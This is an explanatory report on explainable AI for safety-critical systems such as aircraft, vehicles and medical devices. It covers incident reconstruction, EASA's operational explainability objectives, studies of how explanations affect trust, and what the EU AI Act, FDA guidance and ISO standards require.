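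After release, teams watch for changes in the data and in performance figures but almost never measure anything about explanations, according to Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at the company SPRYFOX, in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* The performance of a truck's person detector is hard to measure in service because nobody labels the people it missed. A deployer could compute attributions for, say, one image a minute and track how much relevance falls on the people detected. A drop in November might mean that the detector now relies more on the surroundings, or only that people are wearing darker coats, so the deployer would have reason to collect and label some November images.

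Developers should compare heatmaps numerically. In one 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues gave small pictures of clothing to two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on clothing. With the plain gradient, the two networks' heatmaps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. Anyone checking by eye could easily have concluded that the digit network was working normally.

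### Reconstructing an incident

When a network makes a serious mistake with high confidence, Debes recommends treating it as an incident and investigating in a fixed order. The team first asks whether the fault arose in training or in operation, then tries similar inputs to see whether the failure is isolated. Next it checks whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Of 1,000 detections made with 99% confidence, about 10 should be wrong, so if 80 are wrong the network is badly overconfident. The team uses explanation tools only after these checks. Debes says most teams instead log the case, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the order makes sense because the early steps take little effort and may make the later ones unnecessary.

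Investigators can explain a good deal from logs without looking at the neurons. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash largely from the car's recorded data (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

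The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between these labels several times, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it stopped using the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent unnecessary braking, held back its response. The investigators also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone.

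None of this shows why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Heatmaps might have suggested a reason, which a developer would want before retraining the classifier. But the discarded history and the delay were faults in ordinary software, and engineers could correct both without knowing why the labels kept changing, as Uber later did. Investigators who started with the neurons might have taken months to find these faults, or might have missed them.

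The reconstruction was possible because the car had stored the time, label and predicted path of each object. A log of only the final brake command would have shown little more than that the car didn't stop. The example requirement for the truck therefore includes a recording that engineers can replay. They can calculate a heatmap years later, but only if they have saved the original input and the exact version of the network.

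### Computing time, upkeep and people

The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per image. At a twentieth of a second per image, it would process the 9,963 PASCAL photographs in about eight minutes. LIME would take 69 days at the ten minutes per image it needed for a large network in 2016. Cardozo and colleagues' approach requires 200 trained networks for each shortcut, which is practical for pictures of simple shapes but hardly realistic for a truck's detector.

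People's time is often the bigger constraint. A developer who spent ten seconds on each heatmap would need almost 28 hours to look at one for every PASCAL image, and she might still miss the blue strips around the aeroplanes. Grouping the heatmaps leaves her with a few sets of examples to check. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* presents three connected programs, Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, and uses them to repeat the horse analysis. Users still have to choose how to group and display the results, and the best choice depends on the problem.

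The tools also need upkeep. LRP uses different rules for different kinds of layer, so a team that changes the network's design may have to choose and test the rules again. If the team updates the explanation software at the same time, it can't tell whether a new heatmap reflects a change in the network or in the tool. The team can keep a few networks with planted faults and, after each update, check that the tool still finds those faults.

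The hardest work to plan for is getting from an explanation to a repair. A developer can't tell from a bright patch on a heatmap whether to relabel images, collect new ones, redesign the network or forbid its use in the rain, and each of these may be a different department's responsibility. Debes says many organisations budget for new features but not for finding out why existing models sometimes fail. A team could deal with part of this by deciding before training who will investigate a suspected shortcut, how long they may take, and who can delay a release.

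## What do the people operating the system need to be told?

Operators such as pilots, clinicians and plant controllers have to decide whether to accept, check or override each output while doing the rest of their job. They have less time than an engineer, who can spend an afternoon editing photographs to test a heatmap she doubts. Information about the network is useful to operators if it helps them make a better decision in the time they have.

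A rough rule shows how it could. Checking an output is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that this output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm the error would do if undetected, and c is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose an output has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would find half of such errors, and an undetected error would do harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes of work. The check is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 minutes. If a warning raises the estimated chance of error to 20%, the check is worth up to 100 minutes.

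Information can help an operator by showing how doubtful an output is, or by making a check quicker or more likely to succeed. Checking becomes much riskier in an emergency, because a pilot who is checking an output isn't watching the runway.

### European guidance for the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives unusually specific guidance on what operators need in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper separates "operational explainability", for the people using a system, from the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need. The users include pilots, air traffic controllers and their supervisors, and maintenance engineers.

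How much they need depends mainly on how much authority the system has:

| Level | Example | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Display that helps a crew notice other aircraft | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B, assistance | Assistant that proposes a diversion or a route | Enough to support a decision that the user still makes |
| 2A, cooperation | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work alongside a system that carries out tasks of its own |
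| 2B, collaboration | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A, more autonomous | Ground operator managing several drones | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Flight without a human user | None, because there is no end user |

The entry for Level 1A assumes that the display doesn't change how the crew works. That assumption is reasonable if the display only marks what pilots would have seen anyway. If pilots come to rely on it and look outside less often, they need to know which aircraft it tends to miss.

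Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, describe what a company seeking approval should do. The table applies them to an invented case in which a passenger falls ill and a Level 1B assistant recommends an airport.

| Objective | What it asks for | What it might mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide how far each output that matters to a task needs explaining | The choice of airport needs reasons, but the flying time may not |
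| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Nearest runway too short when wet", with no attribution scores |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge the decision | Runway, weather and distance to a hospital for each option |
| EXP-13 | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her trust in the system | One line in an emergency, a full comparison otherwise |
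| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the detail, where the system allows it | An experienced captain chooses the short version |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation appears | Before the crew turns towards the airport |
| EXP-16 | Provide more on request | The captain can open the weather report behind the advice |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The reasons shown really did determine the ranking |
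| EXP-18 | Train users to handle warnings about low confidence or conditions outside the operating domain | Crews practise choosing an airport without the assistant |
| EXP-19 | Report unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to act | "Weather data two hours old" |

For EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal and the factors behind a decision, the assumptions made in training, the data sources, and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. A captain who knows that the assistant counts fuel costs against a longer diversion can overrule it for the sake of the sick passenger. The sources matter because two pilots may have weather information from different places. If they don't realise this, they may argue about which airport to use without noticing that they have different information about the wind.

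Under the guidance, explanation begins before the flight, in training, where pilots learn how a system behaves. They can later use that knowledge to work out for themselves why it did something, which EASA calls "latent explainability". During a flight, the crew should receive information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, the pilots should know before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies and the action might startle them. Information about longer-term strategy can come while the system is acting. In a time-critical situation, a real-time explanation is neither necessary nor useful, according to the guidance, so it can wait until afterwards.

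Some of EASA's guidance on trust is less convincing. Under EXP-13, EASA notes that a user with little trust in a system may want more detail to build that trust and accept the decision. But her distrust may be justified, and more detail could then lead her to trust the system when she shouldn't. EXP-12 has the safer aim of letting her judge whether a decision is appropriate. EASA does acknowledge in the same guidance that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust, and its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists both over-trust and under-trust as problems (EASA, 2026).

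EXP-17 is the hardest objective to meet. It is one sentence long and, unlike the objectives on relevance, detail and timing, has no suggested means of compliance. An explanation could be clear, brief and prompt but still misdescribe what the network computed. EXP-18 and EXP-19 avoid this problem because a warning that conditions are outside the operating domain doesn't require explaining the network's reasoning.

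In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be far away or absent, and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on its opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps operational explanations separate from those for developers. It also describes two new kinds of oversight, "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring.

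Remote oversight makes explanation harder. A pilot in the cockpit has followed the flight since take-off, but someone managing several drones may know nothing about the one that raises an alert. Before she can use any reason for the alert, she needs to learn where the drone is, what it is doing and how long she has to respond.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in *Halldale's Navigating the Runway* that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. That protects passengers only if the human can tell when the system is wrong. EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

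### What people ask for and what they use

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* reports a study in which researchers presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders in safety-critical nuclear work and asked what information they would want. The researchers compared the answers with how humans explain things to each other. This method suits a place where trying out an unfinished robot would be dangerous, but participants could only say what they expected to want from a machine they hadn't used.

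The same paper gives its own example, a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. The robot abandons its route to one waypoint and goes to another. When the operator asks why, it reports that its sensors detected an obstacle. An inspector might instead ask why the robot can't go to a certain spot. The software would test the instruction without moving the robot, then report that the spot is too close to a waste drum.

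The robot can give these answers because a program using explicit logic chooses between plans that people wrote. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. The robot can therefore report correctly that it turned because of an obstacle, but not why a network mistook a shadow for one. The paper suggests also showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, so she can see that it is a shadow. That may be all she needs to send the robot back.

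In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) were able to compare what people said with what they did. For 18 months, the researchers followed a Norwegian team whose network estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a hospital tried it on nine infants, and a researcher observed them at work for 73 hours.

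The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the network. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups, so the developers showed them predictions. For the first infant, the network predicted a 1% risk, which matched the clinicians' view, and nobody asked for an explanation. For the second, it again predicted 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the infant. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

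The developers watched how clinicians settled disagreements among themselves. When one clinician thought she saw signs of cerebral palsy and her two colleagues didn't, she replayed ten seconds of video three times, until they agreed with her. They barely described what they saw. So instead of a heatmap, the developers drew a graph of the network's predictions for each five-second stretch of video, and the clinicians could replay the stretches with high scores.

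For the third infant, the network gave an overall risk of 8%, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. They kept using the graph for the later infants. The developers, two of whom specialised in explainable AI, were surprised that the clinicians didn't want details of how the network worked.

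This seems to contradict Obaidi and colleagues' finding that interviews are the most efficient way to collect such needs, but Sporsem and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison did not include observation. The participants also differed. Office workers know their personnel software and can say what confuses them about it, while the clinicians had never worked with a network like this one.

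The graph plots the network's own predictions, so it involves no approximation of the network. But it shows only when the predicted risk was high, not why, and the clinicians may not have noticed this limitation. They saw a clenched fist at that point and compared it with what the network had "detected", although the network may have been responding to a leg or a change in the light. They could judge whether the infant's movements looked worrying, but not whether the network's score had a good basis.

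### Do explanations produce calibrated trust?

Data from nine infants cannot show whether the graph improved anyone's decisions, or whether the clinicians relied on the network more when it was right. Testing this requires an experiment in which some recommendations are known to be wrong.

The results also have to be reported separately for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An operator accepts 68 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and does the opposite of what the rest recommend. She makes 78 correct decisions, by accepting 68 right recommendations and rejecting 10 wrong ones. Then the maker adds convincing explanations, and she accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Her correct decisions rise to 76 + 6 = 82. But she also follows 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and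 if those are the errors that injure people, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested for this effect using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In earlier experiments the AI had often been more accurate than the people using it, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it raised their scores. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

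One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The participants were crowd workers with little at stake, which is a reason to look at experiments with professionals.

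*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with a standard model and three with a model that was deliberately biased, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers chose at random which clinicians would also see heatmaps explaining the predictions.

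| What clinicians saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and adding heatmaps reduced that harm by only an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be zero, or large enough to undo more than half of the harm, but probably not all of it. The clinicians were reading case descriptions online. With a real patient, they might have ordered another test before trusting the model.

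In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation by giving 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time if the important area was marked on the image, and 85.3% of the time if they saw similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Marking the image helped physicians accept good advice, but neither kind of explanation protected them much against bad advice. These results fit the warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations can be misleading in decisions about individual patients.

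There is also good evidence that explanations can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when explanations made the AI's answer easier to check. In easy mazes the explanations made little difference, since people could check the answer just as easily without them.

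The difference may be how much the explanation helps people check the system's answer. Someone who sees a proposed route drawn through a maze can follow it and notice that it crosses a wall. A physician who sees a bright patch highlighted on an X-ray still has to work out whether the lung under it is diseased. In terms of the rule above, the route makes a check much easier and more likely to succeed, while the bright patch helps much less. This also means that an explanation can be faithful to the system and still not help people judge how much to trust it.

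### Confidence, training and plain statements of limits

Operators may do better with simpler information than explanations, such as how confident the system is. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people rely on it when it was more likely to be right, but explaining individual predictions did not. The confidence scores still did not make the final decisions more accurate, partly because people tended to be unsure about the same cases as the AI. A pilot who can look out of the window has information that the network lacks, so she may gain more from knowing when to doubt the network.

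An operator who believes an inflated confidence score will check too rarely, and networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, as the digit classifier was about random noise. For this reason, a deployer needs a separate monitor for conditions outside the operating domain, and EXP-18 treats that monitor and the confidence score as two different things to train for.

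Training also has limits. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Physicians who received correct advice from a language model on every case scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors on three cases scored 73.3%. There was no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some mistakes, but it didn't prevent all of them, and general advice to be critical couldn't show physicians which three cases contained the errors.

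A plain statement of limits can do that, if the limits are easy to recognise. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could have read "Overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" in a few seconds and applied it without interpreting an image. Such a statement can't cover faults that nobody has found yet. The developer is responsible for finding those, with the help of edited images, better test sets and perhaps heatmaps. There seems to be little reason for a clinician with a patient waiting to repeat that work.

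Limits that depend on things an operator can't observe are less useful. A pilot can tell that it is snowing, but not that a camera's contrast has fallen below the lowest value in the training data, so the system has to measure the contrast and warn the pilot.

### Sixteen seconds above a runway

EASA's use cases include a visual system that guides an aircraft to a runway. Suppose a network of this kind is guiding an aircraft that is 200 feet above the ground and descending at 12.5 feet per second. The crew has 16 seconds until touchdown. If low sun causes the network to make an error, a heatmap that takes ten seconds to interpret would leave the crew six seconds to decide and act.

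A single warning that the guidance is unreliable is more useful, provided the crew has practised responding by climbing away and trying again. Suppose the guidance goes wrong on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor warns on 99% of those approaches but also on 1% of the others. In 100,000 approaches there would be 99 true warnings and 999 false ones, so only about one warning in 11 would be real.

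The crew should still climb away every time, because another approach uses some fuel and a few minutes, while ignoring a true warning could destroy the aircraft. But pilots who have had ten false warnings may hesitate at the eleventh. Reducing false warnings from 1% to 0.1% would help them, because half of all warnings would then be real. Explaining each warning would not help in the time available. The crew can find out about the sun after landing, when a maintenance engineer can also look at the heatmap.

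### An infant's video

Clinicians had more time to decide about the eighth infant in the hospital study. They had examined the child and concluded that the risk of cerebral palsy was low. The network then estimated the risk at 76%, and most of its five-second predictions were above the 35% threshold.

"My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements in more detail, and the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely. They neither accepted nor dismissed the prediction, and the graph gave them specific parts of the video to review.

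The timing of the predictions may have helped. To limit any effect on the infants' treatment, the hospital let the team show clinicians a prediction only after they had decided what to do next, so they always had their own judgement to compare with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this arrangement among others in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer, reduced reliance on wrong answers more than ordinary explanations did. People also liked these designs less, so a hospital that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred might well get one that leaves them more likely to rely on wrong answers.

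Sporsem and colleagues relate their findings to "evaluative AI", a proposal by Tim Miller, who studies explanation. A system would present evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one answer and defending it. In Miller's example of skin cancer, it would rule out the unlikely conditions and show the evidence for and against the rest. Weighing that evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation, so the approach suits a clinic better than a cockpit at 200 feet.

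Nobody could say at the time whether the network or the clinicians were right about the eighth infant, since specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old. The second look also had a drawback, because nine out of ten children in this screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, and closer monitoring prolongs their parents' worry.

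## What do regulators and certifiers require?

The main texts on high-risk AI in Europe, aircraft, medical devices and cars call for information that a particular reader can use, such as test reports for an authority or known limits for a clinician. None of them requires a developer to explain what individual neurons do, and they mostly let the developer decide how much of this information must come from inside the network. The EU's AI Act is law, the aviation and medical texts are mostly guidance or drafts, and the standards for cars are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

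### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements for AI systems on those it calls "high-risk". One list covers uses such as credit scoring and the safety components of road traffic management and of water, gas and electricity supply. Another covers products that EU safety law already regulates, which in the Act as adopted include medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the first list and from 2 August 2028 for products on the second.

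Article 11 requires developers, before selling a high-risk system, to write technical documentation that shows the authorities that the system complies. An annex lists the required contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and signed test reports. For the digit classifier, a developer could probably meet this requirement by describing the layers, the training procedure and the test accuracy, but the authority would still not know why the network classified noise as a 5.

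Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualifier suggests that a system may lack this ability, as long as deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

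Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system while it runs be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help them, but doesn't require any particular tool.

Suppose a network at a waterworks shuts down pumps that it predicts will fail. To comply, its developer might give the plant controllers a display of recent vibration readings, a note that the network misses one failure in 50 and that nobody has tested it below −10 °C, and a button that keeps a pump running. An attribution chart might help a controller interpret a shutdown, but so might the vibration readings alone.

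The Act comes closest to addressing a network's internal workings in its rules on inspection. An independent body assessing a system may request the trained model, including its parameters, once it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify compliance. It would still have to work out what the parameters do. Many systems, including the waterworks network, never reach such a body because developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

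Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a narrower right, to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower could use this right, but the man hit by a car while under his umbrella could not, because the article covers only uses on the list, and pedestrian detection in cars isn't one of them.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems bind makers of cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new safety rules for these vehicles.

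### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA is now writing such rules for aviation. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA explains that the AI Act applies to aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Aircraft makers will therefore face the Act's transparency and human oversight requirements as aviation rules, which EASA enforces. Slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, titled *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show part of how EASA is doing this, by matching its existing ethics objectives with the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and oversight, and moving concerns about over-reliance into the guidance on human factors.

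EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, expected during 2026 according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 14 regulations and three other sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, so the second proposal is probably the larger job.

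None of this binds aircraft makers yet. The June 2026 draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper is also guidance, and it adds symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules). EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August and calls Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). That paper attributes the difficulty of certifying networks partly to nondeterminism, an explanation that is only half right. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and tracing requirements to weights would be just as hard even if the output never varied.

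### What EASA wants from developers

The terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so its objectives are a good indication of what the final rules may demand. In addition to the objectives for pilots and other operators, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has nine objectives that serve engineers, certifiers and accident investigators:

- **EXP-01 and EXP-02:** list everyone other than the operators who needs explanations, with their expertise, and state what they need them for.
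- **EXP-03:** choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs.
- **EXP-04:** make the system indicate how confident it is in its output.
- **EXP-05 to EXP-07:** monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits.
- **EXP-08 and EXP-09:** record the monitoring results and whatever else is necessary to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

A developer can meet the last six with measurements and recordings, without explaining how the network reaches a decision. For example, a network that guides aircraft to a runway would have to detect that the sun is lower than in any of its training images, but nobody would have to know which neurons the glare affects.

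EXP-03 is the part of the guidance that comes closest to explaining a network at the level of its neurons. For explanations of the whole network, EASA mentions activation maximisation and pictures of what an image network's filters respond to. For single outputs, it mentions saliency maps, displays of activations, and local approximations such as LIME. EASA describes all of these methods as illustrative and expects them to change with research. A developer could choose a different method, and the objective itself includes no test of whether the chosen method is faithful to the network.

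The stated purposes are more demanding than the methods. Under EXP-02, explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that unintended behaviour is absent. Explanations have a fair record of detecting bias, but showing that unintended behaviour is absent is much harder. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments, heatmaps did not reliably reveal a blurred background even to researchers who knew it was there.

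EASA expects explanations to supplement other evidence rather than replace it. It treats "learning assurance", its term for controlled data, training and testing, as a prerequisite for explanation, which it considers impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It also concedes that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough, and expects explanations to fill some of that gap.

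Under the guidance, a company that installs an approved network in a different aircraft has to review its explanation methods again. If it only moves the network to a new computer, the explanation methods can stay as they are, but it has to recheck the confidence indication, monitoring and recording. This makes sense because a faster or slower processor doesn't change what the network has learned, but may change what the system records and when.

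Recording has the most detailed requirements. EASA distinguishes three uses for recordings: airlines check whether their crews use the system safely, the manufacturer looks for drift in the inputs, and officials investigate accidents. Investigators need to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find the point at which cooperation between the crew and the system began to fail. To do that, they may need recordings of voices or pictures of what the crew did. An airborne system needs memory that survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power. EASA's list of data to record doesn't include neuron activations, which investigators could recalculate from the recorded inputs and the same version of the network.

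### Medical devices

In June 2024, the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. They define transparency as how clearly appropriate information is communicated to the people who need it. That information includes a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, so a device could count as transparent even if nobody can describe its logic.

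The principles cover more people than the aviation guidance does, including clinicians, patients, hospital administrators and those who pay for care. These people need information at different times. A hospital choosing an X-ray classifier needs to know where its training images came from. The radiologist needs an on-screen warning when an image comes from an unsuitable scanner, and both need to be told when an update changes how the device performs. The principles are advice, so a manufacturer doesn't break the law by ignoring them.

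The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a more detailed draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device submit, among other things, descriptions of the model, its data and its performance in different groups of patients. It also recommends putting the main facts and limits in the labelling, and gives an example of a "model card", a short summary in a standard form. Manufacturers can follow these recommendations without tracing an output to neurons.

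Under one rule in American law, an explanation can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Some software that advises clinicians qualifies if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. For other software, the FDA's 2022 guidance, revised in January 2026, treats time as part of the test, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A company that sells software for advising on drug doses therefore has a commercial reason to show the software's reasoning. It might also be tempted to show reasoning that is easy to review but doesn't match what its network computes.

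### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and its network may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Developers following the standard consider known hazardous scenarios and try to discover unknown ones. Explanations could help them discover these by suggesting scenarios to test.

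The standard goes further than the medical principles by recommending an analysis of how a network decides. Fresz and colleagues report that this interpretability analysis is meant to show that machine-learning software bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts. The analysis can also serve as a pass-or-fail criterion.

It would be hard to set a pass mark for heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmap scores from faulty and sound networks overlapped, so a pass mark based on them could easily let a faulty network through. A criterion based on behaviour would work better. For example, a company could require that removing the shadows from 300 photographs cause no additional misses.

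ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.) It covers a system's life from safety requirements and data through testing to monitoring on the road. Developers should produce an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI does not create an unreasonable risk. They have to select evidence that suits their system, which can include explanations.

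### Who must be told what, and when

| Text | Force | Who must be told | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and independent assessors | General logic, design choices, data, test reports | Before sale, with updates |
| AI Act, Article 13 | As above | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, risks, any ability to explain outputs | In the instructions for use |
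| AI Act, Article 14 | As above | People overseeing the system | Enough to interpret, override and stop it | During use |
| EASA, EXP-01 to EXP-09 | Guidance, and the basis for proposed rules | Engineers, certifiers, investigators | Chosen explanations, confidence, monitoring results, recordings | In development and after flights or accidents |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Guidance | Clinicians, patients, administrators, payers | Use, performance, limits, and logic when available | From purchase to updates |
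| FDA draft of 2025 | Draft guidance when issued | FDA reviewers, then users | Model, data, performance by patient group, limits | In the application and the labelling |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Safety engineers and assessors | Whether decisions depend on relevant data | During validation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Safety engineers and assessors | An argument with supporting evidence | Throughout the system's life |

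Only EXP-03 and ISO 21448 clearly call for examining how a network decides, and both leave the choice of method open. A developer could satisfy most of the other provisions in the table with test results, stated limits and logs. This is reasonable because little is known about which explanations to believe, but it leaves developers unsure how much is enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise finds that guidance has progressed but that new standards, regulations and testing methods are still needed.

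### Fifteen experts on certification

From January to March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on certification, AI or both about how much explainability is enough, a question these experts would have to answer in practice. All of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers found them through their own professional networks and reminded them that the AI Act calls for "sufficient" explainability.

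The experts disagreed about how much explanations would matter in certification. Some expected them to matter little, either because other measures, such as minimum scores on performance tests, would suffice, or because no explanation method could be robust and comprehensive enough for a complicated application. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, which explanations reveal. Even they regarded an explanation as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still making the judgement.

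The researchers also summarise how much impact each expert expected on certification:

| Expected impact | Experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

These figures are less pessimistic than the paper's overall conclusion that the impact will be limited. All five experts who actively research explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, compared with four of the other ten, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. The five may know better what the methods can do, or they may be biased in favor of their own subject. The sample is too small to tell which, and all fifteen people came from one network of contacts.

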